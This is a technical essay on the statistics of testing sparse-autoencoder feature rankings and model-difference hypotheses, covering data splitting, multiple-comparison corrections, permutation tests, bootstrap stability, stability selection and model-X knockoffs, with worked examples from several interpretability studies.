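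The researcher then needs to correct only for the hypotheses carried over. With 40, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/40, or 0.00125, compared with 0.00000076 for all 65,536 features. If the filter leaves 15, the threshold is 0.05/15, because the filter also used only the first set. The correction must cover every hypothesis carried over, even those that look uninteresting after the test. Reporting only the best few would be a second round of selection, although much smaller than the search through the dictionary.

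*High-Dimensional Inference* (Dezeure, Bühlmann and colleagues, 2014) describes the same reduction in the multiple-comparisons correction for regression with more variables than observations. The method selects variables on one half of the data, tests them on the other half, and multiplies each p-value by the number selected. In regression, the guarantee generally requires selecting nearly all the variables that matter, because omitting one can distort the results for the others. Comparing how often a feature fires in two sets of responses avoids this problem because each feature's difference can be tested on its own, though a real difference missed during selection will go undetected.

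Kempf and colleagues collected the data for such a test but did not calculate p-values. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) does calculate them, using a method without an SAE. A language model reads about 20 pairs of responses from one group of prompts and writes a hypothesis. A second model scores how well held-out responses fit the hypothesis, without being told which model wrote them. A rank test compares the scores, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate at 0.05 across the groups. All responses to one prompt stay on the same side of the split because two answers to the same prompt are often nearly identical.

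### How much evidence 500 prompts give

The verified difference that Jiang and colleagues reported combines frequency and accuracy in one number. With the comparative judge, its counterpart is

$$D = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{n} = \text{frequency} \times (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1).$$

Kempf and colleagues use two invented hypotheses to show that hypotheses with the same *D* can differ in how often they apply and how often they are right. One applies to 10% of prompts and is always right, and the other applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time. Both have a *D* of 0.1.

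They differ just as much in the strength of the evidence. If neither model shows the behaviour more than the other, each verdict is equally likely to go either way. On 500 prompts, the rare hypothesis is right in 50 of 50 verdicts, for a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. The common one is right in 275 of 500, for a p-value of about 0.025. That would pass a single test at 0.05 but fails the threshold of 0.00125 for 40 hypotheses. The common hypothesis would need about 287 correct verdicts to pass.

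The standard error of *D*, if there is no real difference, explains the gap:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\text{frequency}}{n}} .$$

The standard error is 1.4 points for the rare hypothesis and 4.5 points for the common one, so a 10-point difference is about seven standard errors for the rare hypothesis and just over two for the common one.

The same calculation works for the hypotheses that Kempf and colleagues give as examples. The counts below follow from their reported percentages and the 500 held-out prompts.

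| Hypothesis | Method | Frequency | Accuracy | Correct verdicts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Rival | 3.4% | 100% | 17 of 17 | 0.000015 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen gives counter-intuitive, potentially harmful advice | SAE | 17.2% | 96.5% | 83 of 86 | below 0.000001 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen refers back with pronouns and promotes aggressive growth | SAE | 3.4% | 82.4% | 14 of 17 | 0.013 |
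| Gemini preview uses tables to organise information | Rival | 11.4% | 96.5% | 55 of 57 | below 0.000001 |
| Gemini preview uses clear formatting, headings and sections | Rival | 87.4% | 70.0% | 306 of 437 | below 0.000001 |

The first hypothesis, that harmful advice is more common in the fine-tuned model, has a perfect score but applies to only 17 pairs. The evidence for this difference is strong, but the accuracy is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 80% to 100%. The hypothesis about pronouns and aggressive growth also applies to 17 pairs, and it fails the corrected threshold because three of its verdicts were wrong. The confidence interval for its accuracy is 57% to 96%. The formatting hypothesis has the lowest accuracy in the table, but the evidence for it is very strong because it applies to 437 pairs.

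The average accuracies also have 95% intervals, but these do not measure the uncertainty from having only 500 prompts. Kempf and colleagues calculated them across hypotheses, using the number of hypotheses as the sample size, so they describe how much accuracy varies from one hypothesis to another. Testing ten times as many hypotheses would make the intervals about three times narrower, even with no new responses. Because the judge tests all the hypotheses on the same prompts, an unusual set of prompts can shift many of the accuracies in the same direction. Resampling the prompts would capture that uncertainty.

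### What the two sets of prompts share

A split protects against chance differences in the first set, but not against anything that affects both sets in the same way, as near-duplicate prompts can. WildChat contains large families of prompts, each made from one template with small changes. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found one template in as many as 81,196 conversations. In *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025), removing near-duplicates cut about 990,000 conversations to about 520,000. If the template makes up 8% of the collection, as these figures suggest, a random sample would put about 80 copies among 1,000 prompts and 40 among 500 held-out ones.

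Suppose one model adds a disclaimer whenever it sees this template. The difference will appear in the ranking and pass the held-out test with 40 correct verdicts out of 40. The result is accurate for WildChat as it stands, but a claim about how the model answers people in general would rest on a single kind of request. Kempf and colleagues describe no step to remove duplicates.

Other papers that use WildChat have also limited this problem. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) keeps at most five prompts that begin with the same 100 characters, and *Flipping the Dialogue* removes near-duplicates and splits the data by user. Keeping each template family on one side of the split would also stop the same template from both suggesting a hypothesis and confirming it.

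Even without duplicates, a random split gives two samples of the same kinds of prompts, so it cannot show whether a difference extends to other kinds. Pope and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. With prompts about opinions and personality, none of 135 hypotheses passed. With text-completion prompts about people and other subjects, an average of ten out of 50 passed, and these described vaguer and less accurate answers. Pope and colleagues also tested each hypothesis on groups of prompts other than the one that suggested it, which is a harder test than a random split within one group.

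Both sets of prompts also share a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It relabels the features, writes and filters the hypotheses, and scores them on the held-out prompts, so if it misclassifies some style of writing, it will do so in both sets. Its errors can also be hard to predict. In the Gemma experiment, two travel articles advised modest dress "especially for women", and the judge classified one as assuming a female reader and the other as neutral. Random errors of this kind pull accuracy towards 50% and hide real differences, but a consistent error can create a false difference that passes every held-out test. For example, a judge that classified short answers as overconfident would find overconfidence throughout the fine-tuned Qwen's responses, which averaged 68 tokens against the original's 496.

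Checking features on held-out prompts also doesn't test whether the results depend on the choice of SAE. Guo and colleagues, for example, used 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to measure the effects of changing those features, but they used the same SAEs for both sets.

### Lost power and the luck of one split

Holding prompts out reduces statistical power, which is the probability of detecting a real difference. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 prompts in total, and one feature fires on 13% of model A's responses and 7% of model B's. Each other feature fires independently on 10% of each model's responses. If the researcher tests the whole dictionary on all 1,000 prompts, with a Bonferroni threshold of 6.6 points, they detect this 6-point difference about 32% of the time.

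If the researcher ranks features on 500 prompts and tests the top 40 on the rest, the threshold in the second half is lower, at about 6.1 points. But halving the sample raises the standard error from 1.3 points to 1.9, and the feature must first reach about 6.5 points in the first half to enter the top 40. It enters the top 40 about 40% of the time and passes the second threshold about 47% of the time, so it does both only 19% of the time. A feature with a true difference of 8 points is detected 85% of the time without a split and 66% with one. Kempf and colleagues avoided shrinking the first set by collecting 500 extra prompts, but they could instead have used those prompts to make the ranking more precise.

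The theory of this trade-off goes back to a 1975 note by the statistician David Cox, which Vovk (2020) reanalyses in *A note on data splitting with e-values*. Cox imagined several groups of measurements, only one of which has a true mean above zero. He used the first part of the data to pick the group with the highest mean and the second part to test that group alone. He compared this with an exact test that uses all the data and corrects for having picked the largest mean. With ten groups, a true mean four standard errors above zero and a significance level of 0.01, splitting finds the right group and confirms it 64% of the time when 40% of the data is used for selection. The exact test does so 82% of the time. The success rate for splitting falls to 54% when 20% of the data is used for selection, and to 53% when 60% is.

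Cox put the efficiency of splitting at about 80% in this idealised setting, which he considered fairly high. In return, the researcher can use any selection method, even one for which no exact correction exists, such as having a language model pick whatever looks interesting.

His main objection was that the split is random, so two researchers can apply the same method to the same data and reach different conclusions. Vovk split each simulated dataset at random 100 times and found that moderate differences were often significant under one split but not another. Dezeure and colleagues call this a "p-value lottery". The number of hypotheses that Pope and colleagues validated also varied when they reran their method, although their reruns changed more than the split. For a model with ten edited facts, an average of 41 out of 135 hypotheses passed, with a standard deviation of 12 over three runs.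 For a model with much larger changes, the average was 108 and the standard deviation was 2.5.

Repeating the split reduces both problems. Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann proposed a way to do this in *P-Values for High-Dimensional Regression* (2008). To apply it to SAE features, a researcher would randomly divide the prompts in half 50 or 100 times, each time selecting 40 features on one half and testing them on the other. The researcher multiplies each selected feature's p-value by 40 and gives every other feature a p-value of 1. A feature's final p-value is twice its median over all the splits. A feature that enters the top 40 in fewer than half of the splits has a median of 1 and cannot pass, though a variant of the rule uses lower quantiles with a larger penalty. In simulations, repeated splitting found more of the true variables than a single split and selected fewer false ones.

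Cross-fitting uses the data more evenly. The researcher divides the prompts into, say, five parts, ranks features on four and tests them on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been held out once. Every prompt is used for testing, but never to test a selection it helped make. The p-value still depends on how the prompts were randomly divided, so *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) proposes a measure of how reproducible it would be under new splits. *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics* (2023) instead adds splits until the remaining randomness is small.

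Vovk replaces p-values with e-values, which average at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true and grow with the evidence against it. By a common rule of thumb, an e-value of 10 is about as strong as a p-value of 0.01. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, so combining splits this way does not require the factor-of-two correction that the median p-value needs.

These methods suit features better than written hypotheses. A feature is the same in every split, so its p-values can be combined. A language model writes different hypotheses for each split, so someone would have to decide whether "uses more tables" and "organises information visually" are the same hypothesis before combining their results. A researcher could instead repeat the splits for the features alone, and have the language model write hypotheses only from the features that pass. Those hypotheses would still need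 to be tested on responses that none of the splits had used.

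## A permutation test and a bootstrap on a 32,000-feature ranking

A researcher with no prompts to hold out can still test a ranking on the data that produced it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) did this in *Pairwise matrices for sparse autoencoders* by shuffling the labels on their responses to see how large a difference chance could produce, and by resampling the responses to see how far features moved in the ranking.

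They ranked features separately for three models. The ranking described here uses only responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, so it compares different kinds of response from the same model and doesn't show how two models differ. The procedure can also compare two models if the researcher changes how the labels are shuffled.

### Three pools of responses

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave Qwen 20 introspective prompts, such as "what fascinates you?", and 20 procedural ones about recipes and vehicle repairs. They sampled 100 responses to each prompt, for 4,000 in total. Qwen often used words from philosophy of mind when answering the introspective prompts. Eight words, including "consciousness", "existence" and "meaning", each appeared in 25% to 35% of the introspective responses and in at most 0.2% of the procedural ones.

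Pool A holds the 1,633 introspective responses that contain at least one of these words, and pool B holds the 367 that contain none. Pool C holds the 1,994 procedural responses that remained after Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen dropped six that contained one of the words.

Qwen also served as the reader model, with an SAE of 32,768 features on its layer 20 activations. For each response, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen averaged a feature's activation over the tokens, where Jiang and colleagues had recorded only whether it fired. The differences below are therefore in units of activation, not percentage points. They scored feature *i* by

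$$s_i = \frac{z(D_i^{AB}) + z(D_i^{AC})}{2},$$

where $D_i^{AB}$ is the feature's mean activation in pool A minus its mean in pool B, $D_i^{AC}$ is the same difference between pools A and C, and *z* subtracts the average over all features and divides by the standard deviation across features. A feature scores high if it is much more active in pool A than in the other two pools. The top-ranked feature, number 29108, has the label "philosophy of mind" and a score of 29.49.

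A score of 29 means that the feature stands out from the rest of the dictionary, but it doesn't show whether the whole pattern could have arisen by chance. The standard deviation used in the score describes how much features differ from one another, so ten times as many responses would leave the score about the same.

The pools were also bound to differ. Every response in pool A contains one of the eight words, so a feature that fires on "consciousness" has to be more active there. Rejecting the hypothesis that the pools are alike therefore adds little. The test's useful result is a threshold for judging individual features.

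### Shuffling the labels

The null hypothesis of the permutation test is that the pool labels have nothing to do with the activations. If so, any other way of dealing out the labels was just as likely as the real one. The test has five steps:

1. Calculate each feature's mean activation in pool A minus its mean in pool C, and note the largest difference.
2. Combine all 3,994 responses and deal them at random into three pools of the original sizes. Each response keeps its full set of 32,768 values.
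3. Recalculate all the differences and record the largest. This is the maximum statistic for one shuffle.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did so 200 times.
5. Count the shuffles in which the largest difference is at least as large as the one observed.

If *b* out of *m* shuffles reach the observed value, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + m}.$$

The extra 1 counts the real labels, which are one of the possible arrangements. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact when the shuffles all differ from one another and from the original labels. With thousands of responses, repeats are so unlikely that they make no practical difference.

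Many programs report *b*/*m* instead. Phipson and Smyth, in *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), point out that this understates the p-value by about 1/*m* and can give exactly zero. They are most concerned about researchers who then correct for multiple testing, because multiplying a p-value of zero by 32,768 leaves it unchanged.

In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's data, the largest observed difference was 31.55. They then shuffled the data 200 times. The largest difference in each shuffle averaged 1.43, and 95% of these values were between 0.60 and 3.34. None reached 31.55, so the p-value is 1/201, or just under 0.005.

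The difference of 31.55 is for feature 32345, which ranks only 15th. The top-ranked feature, 29108, has a difference of 11.87. The two orders differ because the test uses only the raw difference between pools A and C, while the ranking also uses pool B and standardises both contrasts. The test therefore does not measure whether a feature distinguishes philosophical answers from other introspective answers.

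### One threshold for 32,768 features

A researcher could instead give each feature its own permutation test by comparing its difference with its own 200 shuffled differences. The smallest possible p-value would again be 1/201. The Bonferroni threshold for 32,768 features is 0.05/32,768, or about 0.0000015, so no feature could reach it, however large its difference. Reaching that threshold takes at least 655,359 shuffles, and with that number a feature's difference must exceed all of its shuffled differences. The more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would still select no features after 200 shuffles unless 3,261 features had the minimum p-value.

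The *b*/*m* formula would hide the problem by giving a p-value of zero to any feature that beats all its shuffles. If no feature differed, each would have a 1 in 201 chance of getting that p-value, so about 163 features would pass the Bonferroni correction.

The maximum statistic requires fewer shuffles. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on brain imaging, explains that a family-wise error occurs if and only if the largest chance difference crosses the threshold. A researcher who knows how large that maximum tends to be can therefore set one threshold for the whole dictionary. Repeating the count in step 5 for every feature against the same 200 maxima gives each feature a p-value corrected for the search.

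Feature 29108 passes, as do about ten other features in the top 50, which have a mean activation of at least 5 in pool A and below 0.5 in pool C. About five of the 200 maxima were above 3.34, so at most about five reached feature 29108's value of 11.87, and its corrected p-value is at most about 6/201, or 0.03. More shuffles would make the p-values near the threshold more precise. If the true p-value is 0.05, the estimate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points with 200 shuffles and 0.2 with 10,000. The extra shuffles take little compute because they reuse stored activations.

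The maximum also accounts for correlations between features, because step 2 keeps all of a response's feature values together. The brain-imaging paper permutes whole images for the same reason.

### Removing features that have already passed

The statisticians Westfall and Young extended this test to a step-down version. The researcher first compares the largest difference with the maxima over the whole dictionary. If that feature passes, the researcher removes it, recalculates the maxima over the remaining features and tests the next feature against those. The procedure stops at the first failure. Removing features never raises the threshold, so the step-down version detects every feature the simpler test detects and sometimes more.

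The gain is usually small. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) compared the two versions in 250 simulations with 1,000 permutations each, and found very little difference in power when only a few of the many hypotheses were false. Removing 50 features from a dictionary of 32,768 leaves 32,718 that can still produce a large difference by chance.

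The step-down version might matter more for Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's data. Shuffling mixes pool A's high values with pool C's low ones, so when a feature has a large real difference, its shuffled differences also vary a lot. For feature 32345, the real difference of 31.55 is enough to give the shuffled differences a standard deviation of about 0.5. Much of the average maximum of 1.43 may therefore come from features that truly differ, which the step-down version would remove step by step.

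### Why not shuffle the ranking score?

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did not run the permutation test on the standardised score that produced the ranking, because that score came out larger with random labels than with real ones. They attribute this to the standard deviation across features, which mostly reflects reconstruction noise when the labels are random.

Suppose, for example, that with the real labels the largest difference is 30 and the standard deviation across features is 0.6, so the score is 30 / 0.6 = 50. After shuffling, the largest difference is only 1.4, but nearly all the others are tiny and the standard deviation is 0.02, so the score is 1.4 / 0.02 = 70. The shuffled data seems to contain the stronger effect, even though its largest difference is about a twentieth of the real one.

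Dividing each feature's difference by its own standard error avoids this problem. Brain-imaging studies commonly do this, and *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* describes the permutation test with the largest *t*-statistic in place of the largest raw difference. For SAE features, standardizing keeps common features from setting a threshold that is too high for rare ones. With 1,000 responses per model, features that fire on half of all responses raise the threshold for the raw frequency difference to about 10 percentage points. A rare feature that fires on 6% of one model's responses and 1% of the other's would fall well short of that threshold, even though its difference is about six standard errors.

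### Responses to one prompt are not independent

A permutation test is valid if the data are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that shuffling them does not change their joint distribution. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014) note in *Permutation inference for the general linear model* that the test then controls false positives exactly and works with almost any statistic. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen shuffled individual responses, so they treated all 3,994 as exchangeable. But the responses came from only 40 prompts, and two responses to the same prompt usually resemble each other more than responses to different prompts do.

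The intra-prompt correlation ρ measures this resemblance. With *k* responses per prompt, *n* responses carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 2,000 responses to 20 prompts and a correlation of 0.1, that is 2,000/10.9, or about 183. The true standard error is then 3.3 times the one calculated from 2,000 independent responses. Spreading the same 2,000 responses over 2,000 prompts would avoid the loss.

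A correlation of 0.1 is plausible for this model. Elsewhere in the paper, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen sampled 12 responses to each of eight questions about the model's identity, and 87.5% of the 96 responses contained a disclaimer about being an AI. Treating the responses as independent gives a 95% interval from 79.4% to 92.7%. When they resampled whole prompts, the interval ran from 77.1% to 96.9%. That widening corresponds to an intra-prompt correlation of about 0.1, although eight prompts give only a rough estimate.

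The feature ranking did not include this adjustment. In the real data, all 100 responses to a recipe prompt are on the procedural side of the comparison. Shuffling spreads them over all three pools, so the prompt's peculiarities largely cancel out. The shuffled differences are therefore smaller than those a new choice of prompts would produce, and the threshold is too low.

Brain imaging studies have the same problem, because successive scans of one person are correlated. The review of fMRI methods recommends treating subjects, rather than scans, as exchangeable. Here, prompts correspond to subjects, and the responses to each prompt correspond to scans. In genetics, *Fast and powerful genome wide association of dense genetic data* warns that permutation tests are invalid if they ignore dependence between individuals.

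*Multi-level block permutation* distinguishes two ways to shuffle data that come in groups, or blocks. A researcher can move whole blocks or shuffle the observations inside each one. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's contrasts would need one of each:

- Pools A and C come from different prompts, so the researcher should move whole prompts between the introspective and procedural sides.
- Pools A and B contain responses to the same prompts, so the researcher should shuffle the labels only among responses to the same prompt. Otherwise, a prompt that nearly always produces philosophical answers will contribute mostly to pool A, and features that respond to its subject will look like features of the philosophical style.

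The result for feature 32345, the largest, would remain significant if the test shuffled whole prompts. If the feature were 31.55 units more active on every introspective prompt, its shuffled differences would have a standard deviation of about 5 instead of 0.5, and the observed difference would still be six standard deviations from zero. The result for feature 29108 is less secure because its difference of 11.87 is only about 2.4 times that standard deviation, so shuffled differences for feature 32345 alone could sometimes exceed it. Feature 29108 might pass only in a step-down test, after feature 32345 had been removed from the comparison.

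### The same test for two models

To compare two models on shared prompts, the researcher randomly swaps model labels within each prompt. If each model gave one response per prompt, each pair of labels is swapped independently with probability 1/2. The researcher then recalculates all the frequency differences, records the largest absolute value and repeats the process. The null hypothesis is that, for every prompt, the two models' responses come from the same distribution.

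Shuffling freely across prompts would ignore the correlation between the two models' responses to the same prompt and make the threshold too high. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, the threshold would be near 6 points instead of a little over 4, and real differences that fall between those two values would go undetected.

When each model gives several responses to each prompt, how to shuffle the model labels depends on the claim being tested. Suppose two models each give 100 responses to each of 20 prompts, and a feature fires on all 100 of model A's responses to one prompt and on nothing else. The feature's firing frequency then differs between the models by 5 percentage points. If the researcher shuffles all 200 labels within each prompt, practically no shuffle will reproduce the difference, and the p-value will be as small as the number of shuffles allows. If the researcher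 keeps each set of 100 responses together and swaps only whole sets, half the arrangements give +5 points and half give −5, so the one-sided p-value is about 0.5.

Both results are correct. The models clearly differ on that prompt, but one prompt is no evidence about how they differ on others. A hypothesis such as "Model A asks more clarifying questions" is about prompts in general, so testing it requires the test that swaps whole sets. That test also needs enough prompts, because eight allow only 256 arrangements and the one-sided p-value can't fall below 0.0039. Twenty prompts allow about a million arrangements.

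### Resampling the responses 500 times

The bootstrap estimates how much a ranking would change with new data by resampling the data already collected. From each pool, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen drew as many responses as it contained, with replacement, so some appeared several times and others not at all. They did this 500 times, ranking all the features again each time. A feature's inclusion rate is the share of resamples in which it entered the top 50. Its rank interval covers the middle 95% of its ranks.

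| Feature | Label | Inclusion rate | 95% rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29108 | Philosophy of mind | 100% | 1 to 2 |
| 4405 | Wonder and the cosmos | 100% | 3 to 22 |
| 26221 | AI self-disclaimer | 100% | 8 to 17 |

The other nine features they highlight also had inclusion rates of 100%. The top 12 features at layers 12, 16 and 24 did too, with 300 resamples at each layer. These rates are less informative than they look, because a feature whose rank stays between 3 and 22 never comes close to leaving a list of 50. Features ranked around 40th or 50th are much more likely to drop out, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen give no inclusion rates for them.

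A feature can have an inclusion rate of nearly 50% by chance alone. Suppose all 32,768 features are independent and have the same true firing rate in both groups. The largest observed difference would be about 4.1 standard errors. Across resamples, that feature's difference would vary around 4.1 rather than zero, because the resamples are drawn from the original sample and reproduce its chance differences. The feature would re-enter the top 50 in just under half of the resamples, and the feature ranked 50th would do so in about 11%. An inclusion rate of 99% would require an observed difference of about 6.5 standard errors, which chance would almost never produce.

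This reassurance no longer holds if the researcher resamples individual responses when only the prompts are independent. Suppose each group has its own 20 prompts, with 100 responses per prompt and an intra-prompt correlation of 0.1. Chance differences are then 3.3 times as large as a response-level bootstrap estimates. The top chance feature would seem to be over 13 standard errors from zero and return in more than 99% of resamples. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen resampled responses within pools, so their 100% inclusion rates cannot rule out differences caused by the choice of prompts.

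In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) measured how features in 27 SAEs responded to rewording a prompt or changing its context. They used 1,000 base prompts with several variants of each. Their bootstrap resampled the base prompts, keeping all the variants of each one together.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also kept the eight words fixed, although they had chosen them from the same responses. A bootstrap leaves out the uncertainty from any step it doesn't repeat, and sometimes that uncertainty changes the conclusion. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) trained classifiers on a model's activations to detect whether the model had seen a benchmark during training. One result's p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 when Braun stopped treating an estimated correction as exact and allowed for its variability.

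### Overlap between lists and intervals for ranks

Another way to measure stability is to count the features that two top-50 lists share. If they share 40, the overlap is 80%. Some papers use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists. Here that gives 40/60, or 67%.

Bootstrap lists exaggerate this overlap because the resamples reuse the original responses. In the comparison with no real differences, a resampled list would share about nine of its 50 features with the original. Two lists from separate samples would share 0.08 features on average, so most pairs would share none. A fairer check is to divide the prompts at random into two halves, rank the features on each half and compare the lists.

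Rank intervals have a related flaw. If two features have nearly the same true difference, noise in the original sample puts one ahead, and the bootstrap treats that lead as partly real. Several statisticians have shown that the resulting intervals are too narrow for ties and near-ties. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against bootstrap intervals for ranks when differences between institutions are small. *Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors* (2022) widens the intervals for journals that are close together.

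Hall and Miller, in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009), propose drawing resamples smaller than the original sample. Smaller resamples are noisier, so the bootstrap gives less weight to small leads. When they ranked schools with resamples of 35.5% of the original size, the intervals became 58% wider on average, and the widest covered 81% of the possible ranks. By that standard, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's interval from 3 to 22 for feature 4405 is probably too narrow. The interval from 1 to 2 for feature 29108 is more reliable if its score is far above those of lower-ranked features.

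### Stability selection

An inclusion rate doesn't come with an error rate. Meinshausen and Bühlmann provided one in *Stability Selection* (2008). As *Sparsistent Model Discovery* (2021) sets out the method, the researcher repeatedly draws half the data without replacement, runs the selection on each half and records how often it picks each variable. The researcher then keeps the variables with a selection frequency of at least π, which must be above one half. If each run selects *q* of *p* variables on average, the expected number *V* of false ones satisfies

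$$E[V] \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}.$$

For a top-50 list from 32,768 features and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is 2,500/(0.8 × 32,768), or about 0.1 false features. With a threshold of 0.6, it is about 0.4. The bound is low because a feature with no real difference has little chance of entering a list of 50 out of 32,768, and even less chance of doing so in two separate halves. If the list held 500 features, *q*² would be a hundred times larger and the bound at 0.9 would rise to about 10.

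The bound assumes that all features without a real difference are equally likely to be picked, and that the selection does no worse than random guessing. *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) calls such assumptions unachievable in practice, though the bound proved quite reliable in experiments with the lasso, a common regression method. A ranking by raw frequency difference breaks the assumption of equal chances, because features that fire on half of all responses show much larger differences by chance than rare features do. Dividing each difference by its standard error would make the assumption more nearly true.

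Shah and Samworth drop the assumption in *Variable selection with error control* (2011), but they bound a different quantity, the expected number of selected variables that had a low probability of selection. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) argues that this is practically the same thing, since a noise variable that the method often picks must be strongly correlated with a real one and is hard to call noise. That argument is less convincing for SAE features, since a common feature can have an above-average chance of selection just because its frequency is noisier.

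As with the bootstrap, the half-samples have to consist of whole prompts. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen drew full-size resamples of single responses, so the bound doesn't apply to their inclusion rates.

### Stable but wrong, unstable but right

Resampling detects only instability that comes from the sample, so it can't expose a confound that is present in every resample. In the earlier example of response length, a feature fired on 18% of one model's responses and 33% of the other's, a gap of about eight standard errors with 1,000 responses per model. The feature would pass a permutation test and be selected again in nearly every resample, even if its label described something unrelated to length. Resampling also doesn't show whether an SAE trained with another seed would contain the feature.

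Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's pools A and C differ in subject, format and grammatical person as well as in philosophical vocabulary. Features that respond to any of these differences could hold a stable place in a ranking based on that contrast alone. The contrast with pool B guards against this, because both pools contain answers to introspective prompts. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026), a system for finding patterns in DNA and RNA sequences, checks stability separately from other properties. One group of tests checks whether the same features reappear in random subsamples, another whether each feature is associated with the outcome, and a third whether predictions get worse without it.

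A list can also be unstable when every feature on it is real. Suppose 200 features all have a true frequency difference of 10 points, with a standard error of 1.3, and the rest have none. Which 50 of the 200 rank highest then depends only on noise. Each of the 200 makes the top 50 in about a quarter of new samples, and two lists from separate samples share 12 or 13 features on average. Stability selection with a threshold of 0.9 would probably return few or none of them. A permutation threshold of about 6 points would pass nearly all 200 in every sample, because it depends on the size of each difference, not on how many other features have a similar one.

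## Controlling the false discovery rate with knockoff features

A permutation test evaluates each feature separately, so if ten features respond to the same thing, all ten can pass. Enkhbayar asked the narrower question of which features help predict a label when the other features are already known. To control the FDR, he used knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the features that serve as negative controls.

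The experiment used Pythia-70M, a small language model, and an SAE with 32,768 features on its layer 3. The texts were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation and set a target FDR of 0.1. The method selected 129 features, and he concluded that about 25% of the 512 carry information about sentiment and the rest do not.

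### Building the copies

Barber and Candès introduced knockoffs for linear regression in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014). *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) introduced model-X knockoffs, the version that Enkhbayar used. This version makes no assumption about how the label depends on the features, but the researcher must know the joint distribution of the features, and the texts must be independent of one another.

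Each feature *X<sub>j</sub>* gets a knockoff, written with a tilde. The knockoffs must meet two conditions:

1. Exchanging any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged. Each knockoff therefore has the same correlations with the other features as the original has.
2. Once the real features are known, the knockoffs add no information about the label. This holds automatically if the researcher builds them without looking at the labels.

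If the features follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution with covariance matrix Σ, the researcher can draw knockoffs from a formula. For features centred on zero, it is

$$\tilde{\mathbf{X}} = \mathbf{X}(I - s\,\Sigma^{-1}) + \mathbf{U}L^\top, \qquad LL^\top = 2sI - s^2\,\Sigma^{-1},$$

where **U** is random normal noise. The number *s* controls how far a knockoff departs from its original, because the covariance between the two is the feature's variance minus *s*. With *s* = 0 every knockoff is an exact copy. Exact copies satisfy both conditions, as Roquero Gimenez, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Knockoffs for the Mass*, point out, but they lead to no discoveries because nothing separates a feature from its control.

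The formula only works if *s* is at most twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, and that eigenvalue is near zero whenever some features almost determine one another. Candès and colleagues warn that using one *s* for all features, as Enkhbayar did, therefore gives very low power when there are many features. Enkhbayar added 0.002 to each variance to keep the eigenvalue above zero. With that setting, one pair of duplicates among the 512 features would reduce *s* to about 0.004 for all of them, and a feature with a variance of 1 would then have a correlation of about 0.996 with its own knockoff.

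### From coefficients to a threshold

Enkhbayar next fitted one logistic regression that predicts sentiment from all 1,024 columns, the 512 features and their 512 knockoffs. The fit penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, which pushes the coefficients of unhelpful columns towards zero. Each feature's statistic is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|,$$

the size of its own coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's. If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, the regression has no reason to prefer it to its knockoff, so *W* is equally likely to be positive or negative. Candès and colleagues prove that, given the sizes of all the *W*s, the signs for such features are independent coin flips.

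The negative values can therefore estimate the number of false discoveries. For every useless feature with *W* at or above some threshold *t*, there should be about one at or below −*t*. The knockoff+ rule takes the smallest *t* that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q,$$

where *q* is the target FDR, and selects every feature with *W* at or above it. The added 1 makes the guarantee hold for samples of any size.

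Suppose 13 features have *W* values of 2.1, 1.7, 1.4, 1.2, 0.9, −0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, and *q* is 0.2.

| Threshold *t* | *W* at or above *t* | *W* at or below −*t* | Ratio | Within 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4 | 0 | 1/4 = 0.25 | no |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0 | 1/5 = 0.20 | yes |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 2/5 = 0.40 | no |
| 0.4 | 9 | 1 | 2/9 = 0.22 | no |
| 0.3 | 10 | 1 | 2/10 = 0.20 | yes |
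| 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 3/10 = 0.30 | no |
| 0.1 | 11 | 2 | 3/11 = 0.27 | no |

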